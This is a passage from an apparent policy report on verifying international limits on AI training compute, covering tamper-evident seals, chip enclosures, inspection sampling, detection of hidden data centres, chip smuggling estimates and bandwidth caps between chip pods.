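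Tamper evidence helps most against a covertly adversarial operator, which must avoid being caught. Defenders of computer systems normally have to stop every attack, but *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that this attacker loses if a single attempt fails. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that although some old nuclear seals can apparently be broken, it would probably be difficult to do this undetected on a large fraction of a data centre's chips.

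The chance of catching the operator can fall from 99.9% to 30% if one technique defeats every seal. Suppose the operator has bought samples of the seal and perfected such a technique in a laboratory. There is a 30% chance that the inspectors know which trace it leaves, in which case they notice all 20 defeated seals. Otherwise they notice none. Each check still has a 30% chance of success, but so does the whole inspection, so checking the other 19 seals adds nothing. A laboratory test that measured only the success rate per seal would give 30% whether the true chance of catching the operator was 30% or 99.9%.

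Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the technique leaves no trace an inspector could find, and that each check otherwise succeeds 60% of the time. The detection rate per seal is again 30%, but the chance of catching the operator is about 50%, and using 2,000 seals instead of 20 would not raise it. The Los Alamos results suggest that verifiers should take this possibility seriously, because repeating a successful attack cost so little.

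Inspectorates respond by mixing methods. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a likely removal route with two devices that don't share a weakness, such as two different types of seal, or a seal and a camera. It typically pairs COBRA seals with metal caps for this reason. If a single technique could defeat every seal of one type with a 70% chance of escaping notice, adding a second type with the same odds would reduce that chance to 49%, provided the two chances were independent. A camera may complement a seal better than a second seal would, because deceiving a camera takes different skills. O'Gara and colleagues similarly suggest using many designs for the security features on the chips themselves, so that an attacker who broke one design could use only a fraction of the chips.

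Before approving any sealing system, the IAEA has an independent body look for weaknesses in it. Inspectors are therefore more likely to already know about a technique that an operator uses to defeat a seal, though a state with a good laboratory may still find one that the assessors missed.

The calculation assumes that one suspicious seal is enough to expose the operator, but seals can also be damaged by accident, for instance when technicians knock into them or wires fray. If 1% of the 2,500 seals at a site were damaged accidentally between visits, an inspector would find 25 damaged seals even if the operator was honest. If the operator had defeated 20 other seals and the inspector detected 30% of those, that would add about six more. The verifier would need a way to tell tampering from accidents, such as opening every server with a damaged seal and comparing its contents with the records.

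### Enclosures for AI chips

Several proposals would put AI chips in cases that respond to a breach immediately, without an inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a case that holds the AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor", a small chip that can check whether the AI chip complies with the rules. If anyone tampers with the case, the electronics wipe the secret information inside, including the private key used to sign reports. They can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

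If public-key cryptography failed, wiping a private key in response to tampering wouldn't stop an operator who could calculate the same key from the public one. Blowing the fuses would still work, because it would make the chip itself useless.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes several ways to detect a breach. The walls can contain a fine mesh of conductors, and drilling through the mesh changes its electrical properties. Sensors can also detect a foreign object inside the case by how it alters radio waves. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) applies radio sensing to whole systems, with a panel that can change how it reflects the waves. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

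A case doesn't need the battery if the mesh also serves as a physically unclonable function, which derives a secret key from the mesh's exact electrical properties. Damage to the mesh then destroys the key. But generating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Losing the key must also make the chip unusable, for example because the chip can no longer decrypt its firmware. As with seals, one success would defeat the protection on every chip, because an operator who obtained a single unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on all of them.

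Heat makes it hard to enclose an AI chip. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, all of which has to leave the case. A protective layer between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger case around the chip and cooler would need openings for air or liquid, and each opening is a possible way in. One idea is to fill the air openings with metal foam that blocks any straight path, and to monitor the foam by radio.

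A case around a whole rack is quicker to design than one around a single chip, because it needn't fit the electronics as closely. But a single breach would expose every chip in the rack, and the more chips a case contains, the sooner one of them will need repair. Operators could include spare chips and leave the broken ones in place. This is easier where chips communicate through a central switch than where each passes data to its neighbours, as Google's TPUs do.

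Similar cases already protect small security processors, such as those that store keys for banks. Only four devices on sale in mid-2025 had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* still says that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost of doing so per device is hard to estimate. If each chip took a specialist several days, a state could open a few for study but not 10,000 for a training run. If the first success produced a quick, cheap method, the enclosures would provide little more protection than the seals at Los Alamos.

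No public test has yet shown that such an enclosure can protect a working AI data centre against a state. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, and Jonathan H describes its aims in a recruitment notice. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that chips that self-destruct when tampered with were one to five years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that designs with a guarantee processor still need research, and argues that verifiers should aim for tamper-evident hardware, as the IAEA does, rather than tamper-proof hardware. A tamper-evident case would probably be simpler and quicker to build, since it needs no self-destruct mechanism and perhaps no battery. It would suit sites where inspectors come often enough to find a breach before the operator has gained much from it.

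## On-site inspection and chip counting

A seal preserves a cabinet's contents only from the day an inspector closes it, so inspectors first have to check what is inside. At a declared site, they record which chips are present as a baseline and compare the site with that record on later visits. Scher and Thiergart rate counting chips and checking their identifiers as highly feasible within a year. They see the difficulty as political, because a state has to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

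### Establishing the baseline

The operator first declares the chips it has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes detailed rules for this declaration and includes a draft treaty. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

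Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and interconnects, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would first have to give 14 days' notice and get approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, so an operator couldn't explain a missing chip by saying it had failed and been scrapped.

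The inspectors then check the declaration on site. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the operator sends an inventory, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors in advance of the visit. The names matter because, in the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. On arrival, the inspectors check credentials, count the chips and compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory.

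Baker adds several steps from nuclear inspection. Inspectors compare the building with its declared layout to find secret rooms, and they enter rooms that supposedly contain no chips. They also watch the exits during the count to stop the operator from moving servers from an uncounted room to one already counted. To prevent similar transfers between two sites, inspectors could count both on the same day or seal each rack after counting it.

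### How many chips to examine

Examining every chip at a large site would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. Suppose a site should have *N* chips, *M* of them are missing or altered, and the inspector examines *n*. The chance of finding at least one of the *M* is

1 − C(*N* − *M*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only good chips.

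If *M* = 1,000 of *N* = 100,000 chips are bad and an inspector examines *n* = 300 at random, the first chip is good with probability 99,000/100,000. If it is good, the second is good with probability 98,999/99,999, and so on. Multiplying the 300 fractions gives a probability of about 0.049 that every examined chip is good. The inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip after examining only 0.3% of them.

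What matters most is the proportion of bad chips, so a sample of 300 would also be enough to find 10,000 bad chips among a million. When *M* is small, the sample has to be much larger:

| Missing or altered chips, out of 100,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 100 | 26% | 2,950 |
| 17 | 5% | 16,200 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

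The third row is for an operator that has removed one more chip than the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites. For quick estimates, Baker uses a simpler formula, *n* = log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *M*/*N*), where *p* is the desired chance of detection. This formula allows for picking the same chip twice, so it gives larger samples, such as 17,600 instead of 16,200 for 17 missing chips. It is unusable for a single missing chip because it gives a sample of almost 300,000, three times as many chips as the site holds.

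The rule determines how small an *M* the verifier should worry about. A thousand H100s could reach the draft treaty's cap in 29 days, but a hundred would need about 290 days, which leaves time for nine monthly visits. If the inspector drew a new sample of 300 at each visit, the chance of finding at least one of the hundred missing chips would rise from 26% after one visit to 93% after nine.

The inspector should examine one chip in each of 300 servers. Opening 38 servers with eight chips each would be quicker and also yield about 300 chips, but an operator would probably remove whole servers. If 125 of the site's 12,500 servers were missing, a sample of 38 would have only a 32% chance of including one of them.

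The formula also assumes that an examination always exposes a fake chip. If each fake independently had a 50% chance of passing, the chance of detecting at least one would fall from 95% to 78%. If every fake passed, inspectors would detect none, however many chips they sampled.

Inspection also interrupts the operator's work. Baker roughly estimates the lost computing time by assuming that examining one chip takes 100 chips out of use for a day. The operator would then lose 30,000 chip-days for a sample of 300 chips, or about 0.08% of the site's annual capacity.

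### What identifies a chip

Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then a signed attestation from the chip. If the operator can forge the signature, the attestation is useless and the inspector has to rely on the chip's physical properties. Most of the judgements below come from reasoning about how chips are built, because there have been few trials.

| Evidence | What it shows | How easily an operator could fake it |
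|---|---|---|
| Label or engraved serial number | Which chip the operator says it is | Very easily |
| Packaging | The model, from its size, connectors and visible parts | Fairly easily, with the package of a scrapped chip |
| X-ray image | Whether a processor and memory are inside | With a broken chip of the same model |
| Timed test calculation | Whether the chip works and is as powerful as declared | Only with another chip of similar power |
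| Electrical fingerprint | Which individual chip it is | Unknown |
| Cutting a sample open | Whether someone has altered the circuits | With great difficulty, but the test destroys the chip |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a scheme whose strictest level of auditing includes short-notice visits and destructive testing of hardware. The scheme's designers do not consider this feasible yet.

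For a simple count, the test calculation is probably the most useful method. The inspector picks a server, unplugs its network cables so that it can't use chips elsewhere, starts it from the inspector's own drive, and times a calculation with a known answer. A dummy chip can't do the calculation, and a weaker chip takes too long. An operator could still hide a declared chip and put an undeclared one of equal power in its place, but it would then have no more hidden computing power than before. The test needs no cryptographic key because the inspector ignores what the chip reports about itself.

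The test doesn't show which individual chip is in the server. This matters if, for example, the operator might swap a chip that has a monitoring device for one that doesn't. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to tell chips apart by small manufacturing differences. Their program makes a chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and records their order of arrival. A random number from the verifier changes the delays before each race, so the operator can't simply replay an old answer.

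Tee and Happel tested the fingerprinting program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100%. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint stays the same after transport or changes in temperature, that it remains unique among many thousands of chips, or that an attacker can't simulate it. The method would need no public-key cryptography as long as the list of expected answers stayed secret.

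The verifier also has to record each fingerprint before the operator can substitute another chip, which is easiest at the factory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes following random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. If inspectors first recorded fingerprints at the data centre, they could later show that a chip was the one the operator had presented then, but not where it had come from.

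### Keeping the count accurate

An operator could move chips after the inspectors leave. Cameras are the usual precaution, and the IAEA operates more than 1,400 of them. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on the other. They also describe a system from nuclear inspection that adds laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. An operator that sent the verifier AI-generated video would then have to defeat the scanners as well.

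Inspectors can also check what leaves a site. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile plants for 13 years. They could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. An AI chip fits in a rucksack, so guards at a data centre would have to search people too.

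Avellar and Grunewald propose another check that requires no visit. The verifier picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate. An owner that had smuggled them to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. Removing a few chips should be a small burden, since data centres already replace faulty ones. At one American computing centre, about 0.45% of 1,056 chips needed replacing each year. The owner could still send a different chip with a copied serial number, so the receiving staff would need a reliable way to identify it.

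### Short-notice visits and permanent inspectors

A short-notice inspection is better at revealing missing chips than misused ones, because an operator with a day's warning can delete a program but would struggle to bring a thousand chips back from abroad.

Inspections should happen at unpredictable times. If they fell on a fixed day each month, an operator could fit a 29-day training run between visits. With visits on 12 random days a year, the chance of at least one falling during such a run would be about 63%, though the inspector would still have to recognise the run.

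Arms control has used both periodic inspections and continuous monitoring, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) collects several examples. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year. Its predecessor, START I, also allowed continuous monitoring of certain facilities. Baker reports that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. The agency has more than 700 facilities to cover, and a full inventory of a large one can take up to ten inspectors one to two weeks.

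The Chemical Weapons Convention adapts routine inspections to the danger of the chemicals at each site. It also allows challenge inspections at short notice on suspicion of cheating. Countries have declared 97 former weapons plants under the convention, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed.

Permanent inspectors are common in domestic regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate without government inspectors on site. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, so two resident inspectors would still need cameras and seals. Their main advantage is that they could investigate a broken seal or an unexpected delivery the same day.

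Random visits are probably enough to check that chips are still present. Permanent inspectors are worth the extra cost where an operator could finish a violation between visits or hide it within hours of a warning.

Either arrangement lasts only as long as the state allows it. The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections during the Covid-19 pandemic, while the IAEA continued its inspections. Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty.

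The draft treaty on superintelligence provides for continuous on-site verification at declared facilities and challenge inspections at suspected undeclared sites. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council that approves these inspections decides by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, where the other would most want one.

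### Chips that are switched off

The draft treaty would let the coalition's technical body choose how to monitor declared facilities, with options including resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and repeating some of the operator's declared calculations. If the body decides that these can't rule out prohibited training, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or other approved means would have to continually confirm that they stay off.

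Confirming that chips are powered off is the simplest task for which physical inspection gives strong evidence. The verifier doesn't have to work out what a chip is computing, because a chip without power computes nothing. An inspector could test a sample of the chips, disconnect the power, seal the circuit breaker in the "off" position and point a camera at the racks. Chips in storage are even easier to verify because they have no power cable to check.

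Cheating would also stand out in a hall that is supposed to be off, because almost nothing else there would be drawing power. A hundred H100s running in secret would draw about 100 kilowatts, or a kilowatt each. In a busy hall of 10,000 chips, that would be 1% of the load, and a verifier could easily mistake it for a normal fluctuation.

This evidence requires no cryptography if inspectors read the meter and check the seals and recordings in person. To confirm between visits that the chips are still off, the verifier would need a resident inspector or a remote sensor. A remote sensor would need at least a shared secret key to prove its readings were genuine.

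An operator could still cheat by replacing working chips with dummies before the first inspection, or by running a hidden cable from another power source. Inspectors can address the first risk with the test calculation and the second by searching the room. Neither check would stop a state from expelling the inspectors and switching everything back on, though the verifier would know about it. Shutdown also deprives the owner of all use of the chips.

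### Managed access

Inspectors who can see enough to check compliance may also see trade or military secrets. Nuclear and chemical inspections usually address this through managed access, in which the two sides agree in advance what inspectors may see, touch and take away. At the former missile plants, for example, American and Soviet inspectors could scan departing vehicles but not enter them or the plants. IAEA staff face criminal penalties if they leak confidential information.

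The draft treaty has similar rules. Both the inspected country and the one that requested a challenge inspection must approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the treaty. When inspectors review a training run, they may not take data or storage devices out of the building. Sensitive sites may have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. Countries should also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers, so that inspectors see less unrelated work.

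An inspector can count chips without learning much else about the operator. The operator can take a server off its normal work, remove the drives and switch it off before the inspector touches it. An AI chip's main memory loses its contents without power, so the inspector can run a test calculation without learning anything about the operator's models. The number of chips may itself be secret, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

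Checking what chips are doing is harder to reconcile with secrecy. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run, but not enough to see exactly which tasks the chips perform. They leave open how to do this.

Managed access can also let an operator hide missing chips. An operator allowed to close off 2% of a site with 100,000 chips could leave a thousand empty slots there, and no sample from the other 98% would reveal them. The inspector should therefore choose the sample before the operator says which racks are sensitive. If the operator then refuses access to a chip in the sample, the inspector should count it as missing until other evidence accounts for it.

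Six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors' job appears to be different from inspecting chips. The companies' agreement with the White House is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The auditors are to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). That task does not in itself entitle them to count chips or open servers, so their access to hardware would probably depend on what each company agrees with its auditor. Avellar and Grunewald propose that private auditors accredited by the US government inspect exported chips, but no such accreditation system exists yet.

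## Finding undeclared data centres and chips

Inspectors may confirm that all 20,000 chips at a declared site are present and doing permitted work, while the operator breaks the training cap with chips in another building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a verifier that can't find hidden sites monitors only the chips that operators choose to show. A verifier can search for hidden sites from outside, or account for chips from the factory onward and look for any that are missing.

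### Satellite images

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, which it finds through news reports, company announcements, permits and satellite images. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators beside it, and a substation connecting it to the grid.

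Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling capacity shows roughly how much power its computers can draw. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and calculate how much heat they can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

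Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site estimated at 100 MW probably draws between 71 and 140 MW. Errors can be larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. They first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

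These margins apply to sites that Epoch AI has already found. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It looks mainly for the largest sites and warns that many below 100 MW are missing. Most owners were not trying to hide their sites, so a search for secret ones would probably find a smaller share.

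The best public evidence on smaller sites is a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer, which Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Clymer's classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten explain this by the cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary as a site shrinks:

| H100 chips | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
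| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings, but only 3% of smaller American commercial buildings have towers |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of American commercial buildings |

They acknowledge that one small study cannot establish the size of the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better. False alarms also matter, because a program that wrongly flagged one building in a thousand would produce a thousand false leads in a search of a million buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a verifier cannot rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if the operator actively hides it.

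### Heat

A thermal camera can show both where a building is and whether it is in use. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images from space, published an image of a bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers about 3.5 metres. The satellite that probably took it failed in December 2023, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. Its successor, HotSat-2, has supplied images since 2026, and UP42's *SatVu* includes one of a data centre in Abilene, Texas. Both sites are among the largest of their kind, so the images do not show how small a site the camera could detect.

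An operator could put the chips underground or pump their heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a seabed site with 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 to 200 MW. A current 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep, flowing at 0.17 metres a second, would carry about 170 cubic metres of water past the site each second. Warming one cubic metre by a degree takes 4 million joules, so 200 MW of heat would warm the current by only 0.3 °C, which is within the natural variation of the sea surface.

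Building such a site would be harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables needed, and satellites can track these ships. A large training run also needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues therefore consider a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building a more likely hiding place. Satellite images might still show the excavation or construction, unless the operator finished it before the verifier started looking.

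### Electricity and equipment purchases

A data centre uses about as much electricity at night as by day, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Utility records could therefore reveal a 10 MW site, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similarly steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A site with 100 chips uses no more electricity than an ordinary mid-size business, of which there are millions.

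Grid records can only suggest where to look, unlike a meter inside a declared site. The verifier also needs the utility's cooperation, which a hostile state could forbid. Wasil and colleagues point out that an operator could put the data centre inside a power plant, where its consumption might never appear in grid records. A military reactor could also power the data centre. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts.

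Purchases can reveal a site before it opens. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests examining the records of data-centre suppliers, since these buildings need many specialised components besides chips. An order for cooling towers would stand out if the buyer had no large building to cool. Smaller sites are harder to spot because the chillers for a 1 MW data centre are the same ones hospitals buy. Purchase records therefore probably stop being informative at about the same site size as satellite images do. An order for a large transformer shows only that someone plans to use a lot of power. Operators could also split orders among shell companies or use equipment they bought before the agreement.

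Whistleblowers can expose a site of any size, but a small one has fewer employees who might talk.

### The size of a hidden site

An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations in a year, so an operator would need about 7,900 of them to perform 10²⁶ operations in a year at one hidden site. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts per chip including supporting equipment. At that rate, the site would draw about 9.5 MW. At Teague and colleagues' figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it would draw about 12 MW.

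| Operations in one year | H100s needed | Power at 1.2 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 | 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 790 | 1 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 9.5 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 79,000 | 95 MW |

A site for 10²⁶ operations is thus close to the size at which Clymer's classifier began to fail, and it could be smaller. Most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, and an H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 4,000 chips drawing less than 5 MW would be enough to finish in a year. Taking two years would halve the number of chips and the power, and newer chips do more work per watt. Outside signals might therefore help to enforce a cap of 10²⁷ operations, but a state could probably evade a cap of 10²⁵ without attracting attention.

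### Accounting for chips from the factory

Far fewer places make AI chips than could house them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 fabrication plants are involved. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently build a secret plant for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex.

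One proposal is to track every new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation at a monitored site. Inspectors at the plant would need to count the chips that fail testing as well as those that pass, since the plant could otherwise report good chips as rejects and divert them. Memory shipments offer a second check, because a secret batch of processors would need memory too. The verifier would then record each sale and shipment and compare the total with what inspectors find.

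Suppose the plants make a million chips in a year. Inspectors count 980,000 at declared sites and certify that 5,000 were destroyed, and another 7,000 are in transit. The remaining 8,000 are missing. They are only 0.8% of the total, but they would be enough for the hidden site that performs 10²⁶ operations in a year.

Inspectors could keep these accounts on paper, without cryptography, if they could reliably identify the chips. Customs records can help them find discrepancies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a September 2026 analysis that found China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but does not prove smuggling.

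### How many chips are missing

No verifier has kept such accounts from the start, so any new system would begin with an unknown number of chips already missing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Using these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten roughly estimate that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns a chip does not tell the verifier which building it is in.

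Undeclared chips include smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer chip counts as more than one H100. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. It added up the smuggled chips alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave a median of 700,000. Much of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that has been detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

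Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, extended that estimate to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's seller calculation also draws on CNAS. Part of the original evidence was a set of 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

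An alleged case involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed shows how reconciliation works. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, in storage or absent from the catalogue, and only a physical count could establish which. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told senators on 3 December that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China.

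China could declare smuggled chips under a treaty, so they would not necessarily be hidden from a future verifier. But even the low estimate of 290,000 smuggled chips is more than 36 times the number the hidden site would need.

### Chips or buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both, but concentrating on chips. Their argument has three premises.

Some proposals assume that a verifier cannot reliably detect every data centre that matters. A state could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Satellite evidence supports this assumption for small sites but not for the largest, which are hard to hide.

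Scher and Thiergart also argue that chips are closer than data centres to what the rules regulate. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so inspecting every large data centre would waste effort and expose sensitive government systems. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so AI's share has probably grown since that estimate. The argument also depends on a clear definition of an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart concede that if operators could pool gaming processors for training, a register of specialised chips would miss them.

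The remaining premise is that a narrow supply chain is easy to monitor. This is convincing for chips not yet made, but it does not help find those already sold. Smugglers can also divert chips after they leave the factory, so having few manufacturers is not enough to keep track of them.

Spreading training over many small sites makes the buildings harder to find but usually requires more chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates an operator who uses low-communication training across sites that each have no more computing power than 16 H100s and are linked by ordinary internet connections. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in about two years takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware, or about 75,000 H100s. A single site working for two years at the rate in the worked example would need about 3,900, so splitting the run this finely takes at least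 19 times as many chips. The resulting model would also be only about as good as one trained efficiently with a fifth of the computation.

Chip accounting is therefore more likely to expose the dispersed operator than the single-site operator, as Rahman argues. But 75,000 chips are only 7.5% of the million that may already be unaccounted for. At the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴, the simulated operator needs only two sites and 32 chips, for $1.6 million. No register is likely to be accurate enough to reveal 32 missing chips among millions.

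The larger figures are uncertain. Rahman estimated efficiency from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to as many as 250 times that number. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. The result for the lower cap requires much less extrapolation.

If the verifier could track every new chip, it would need to search for existing undeclared chips only once, when the agreement began. But any chips it missed would become more useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 7,900 chips running for a year to train today would take about 880 two years later, so the verifier would have to lower the cap and search for much smaller sites.

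## Limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips

Inspectors who have found and counted an operator's chips still don't know what the chips are computing. Capping bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can exchange per second, is a milder measure than switching the chips off. The verifier divides a site into pods of chips and allows only slow links between pods. The operator can still use the chips to answer customers' questions, but the slow links make it hard to train a model across pods.

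Engineers give network speeds in bits per second and file sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a limit of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) lets through 125 kilobytes per second (kB/s).

### Why training needs more bandwidth

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the traffic between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, during training. After each training step, the copies exchange gradients, which contain one number per weight. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, each copy sends and receives 671 billion × 2 bytes = 1.342 terabytes (TB). If a step takes ten seconds, that is about 134 gigabytes (GB) per second in each direction.

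For inference, the traffic consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A chip running this model handles at most about 10,000 tokens a second, and each token fits in two bytes. A pod of 72 chips therefore exchanges at most about 72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.4 megabytes (MB) a second with the outside. Training needs about 93,000 times as much bandwidth.

If the verifier caps the link at 1 MB/s in each direction, one exchange of gradients takes 1.342 million seconds, or about 15.5 days, after ten seconds of computing. The same cap would reduce a fully loaded inference pod's output by about 30%, or perhaps not at all if the operator compressed the text. Scher and Thiergart expect that compression could shrink a token to less than one bit, which would bring the pod's traffic below 90 kB/s.

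### Training with rare exchanges

An operator facing such a cap would probably turn to a low-communication method such as DiLoCo, which dates from 2023. Each pod trains alone for many steps, then the pods exchange the total change in each weight, average the changes and continue from the same weights. With 500 steps of ten seconds between exchanges, the pods compute for 5,000 seconds at a time. But the list of changes is as long as a gradient, so sending it still takes 15.5 days. Each round therefore takes 1.347 million seconds, compared with 5,000 without a cap, which makes the run about 270 times slower.

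Compressing the changes reduces the delay further:

| Training method, 671 billion weights | Data per exchange | Time to send it at 1 MB/s | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange after every step | 1,342 GB | 15.5 days | 134,000 times |
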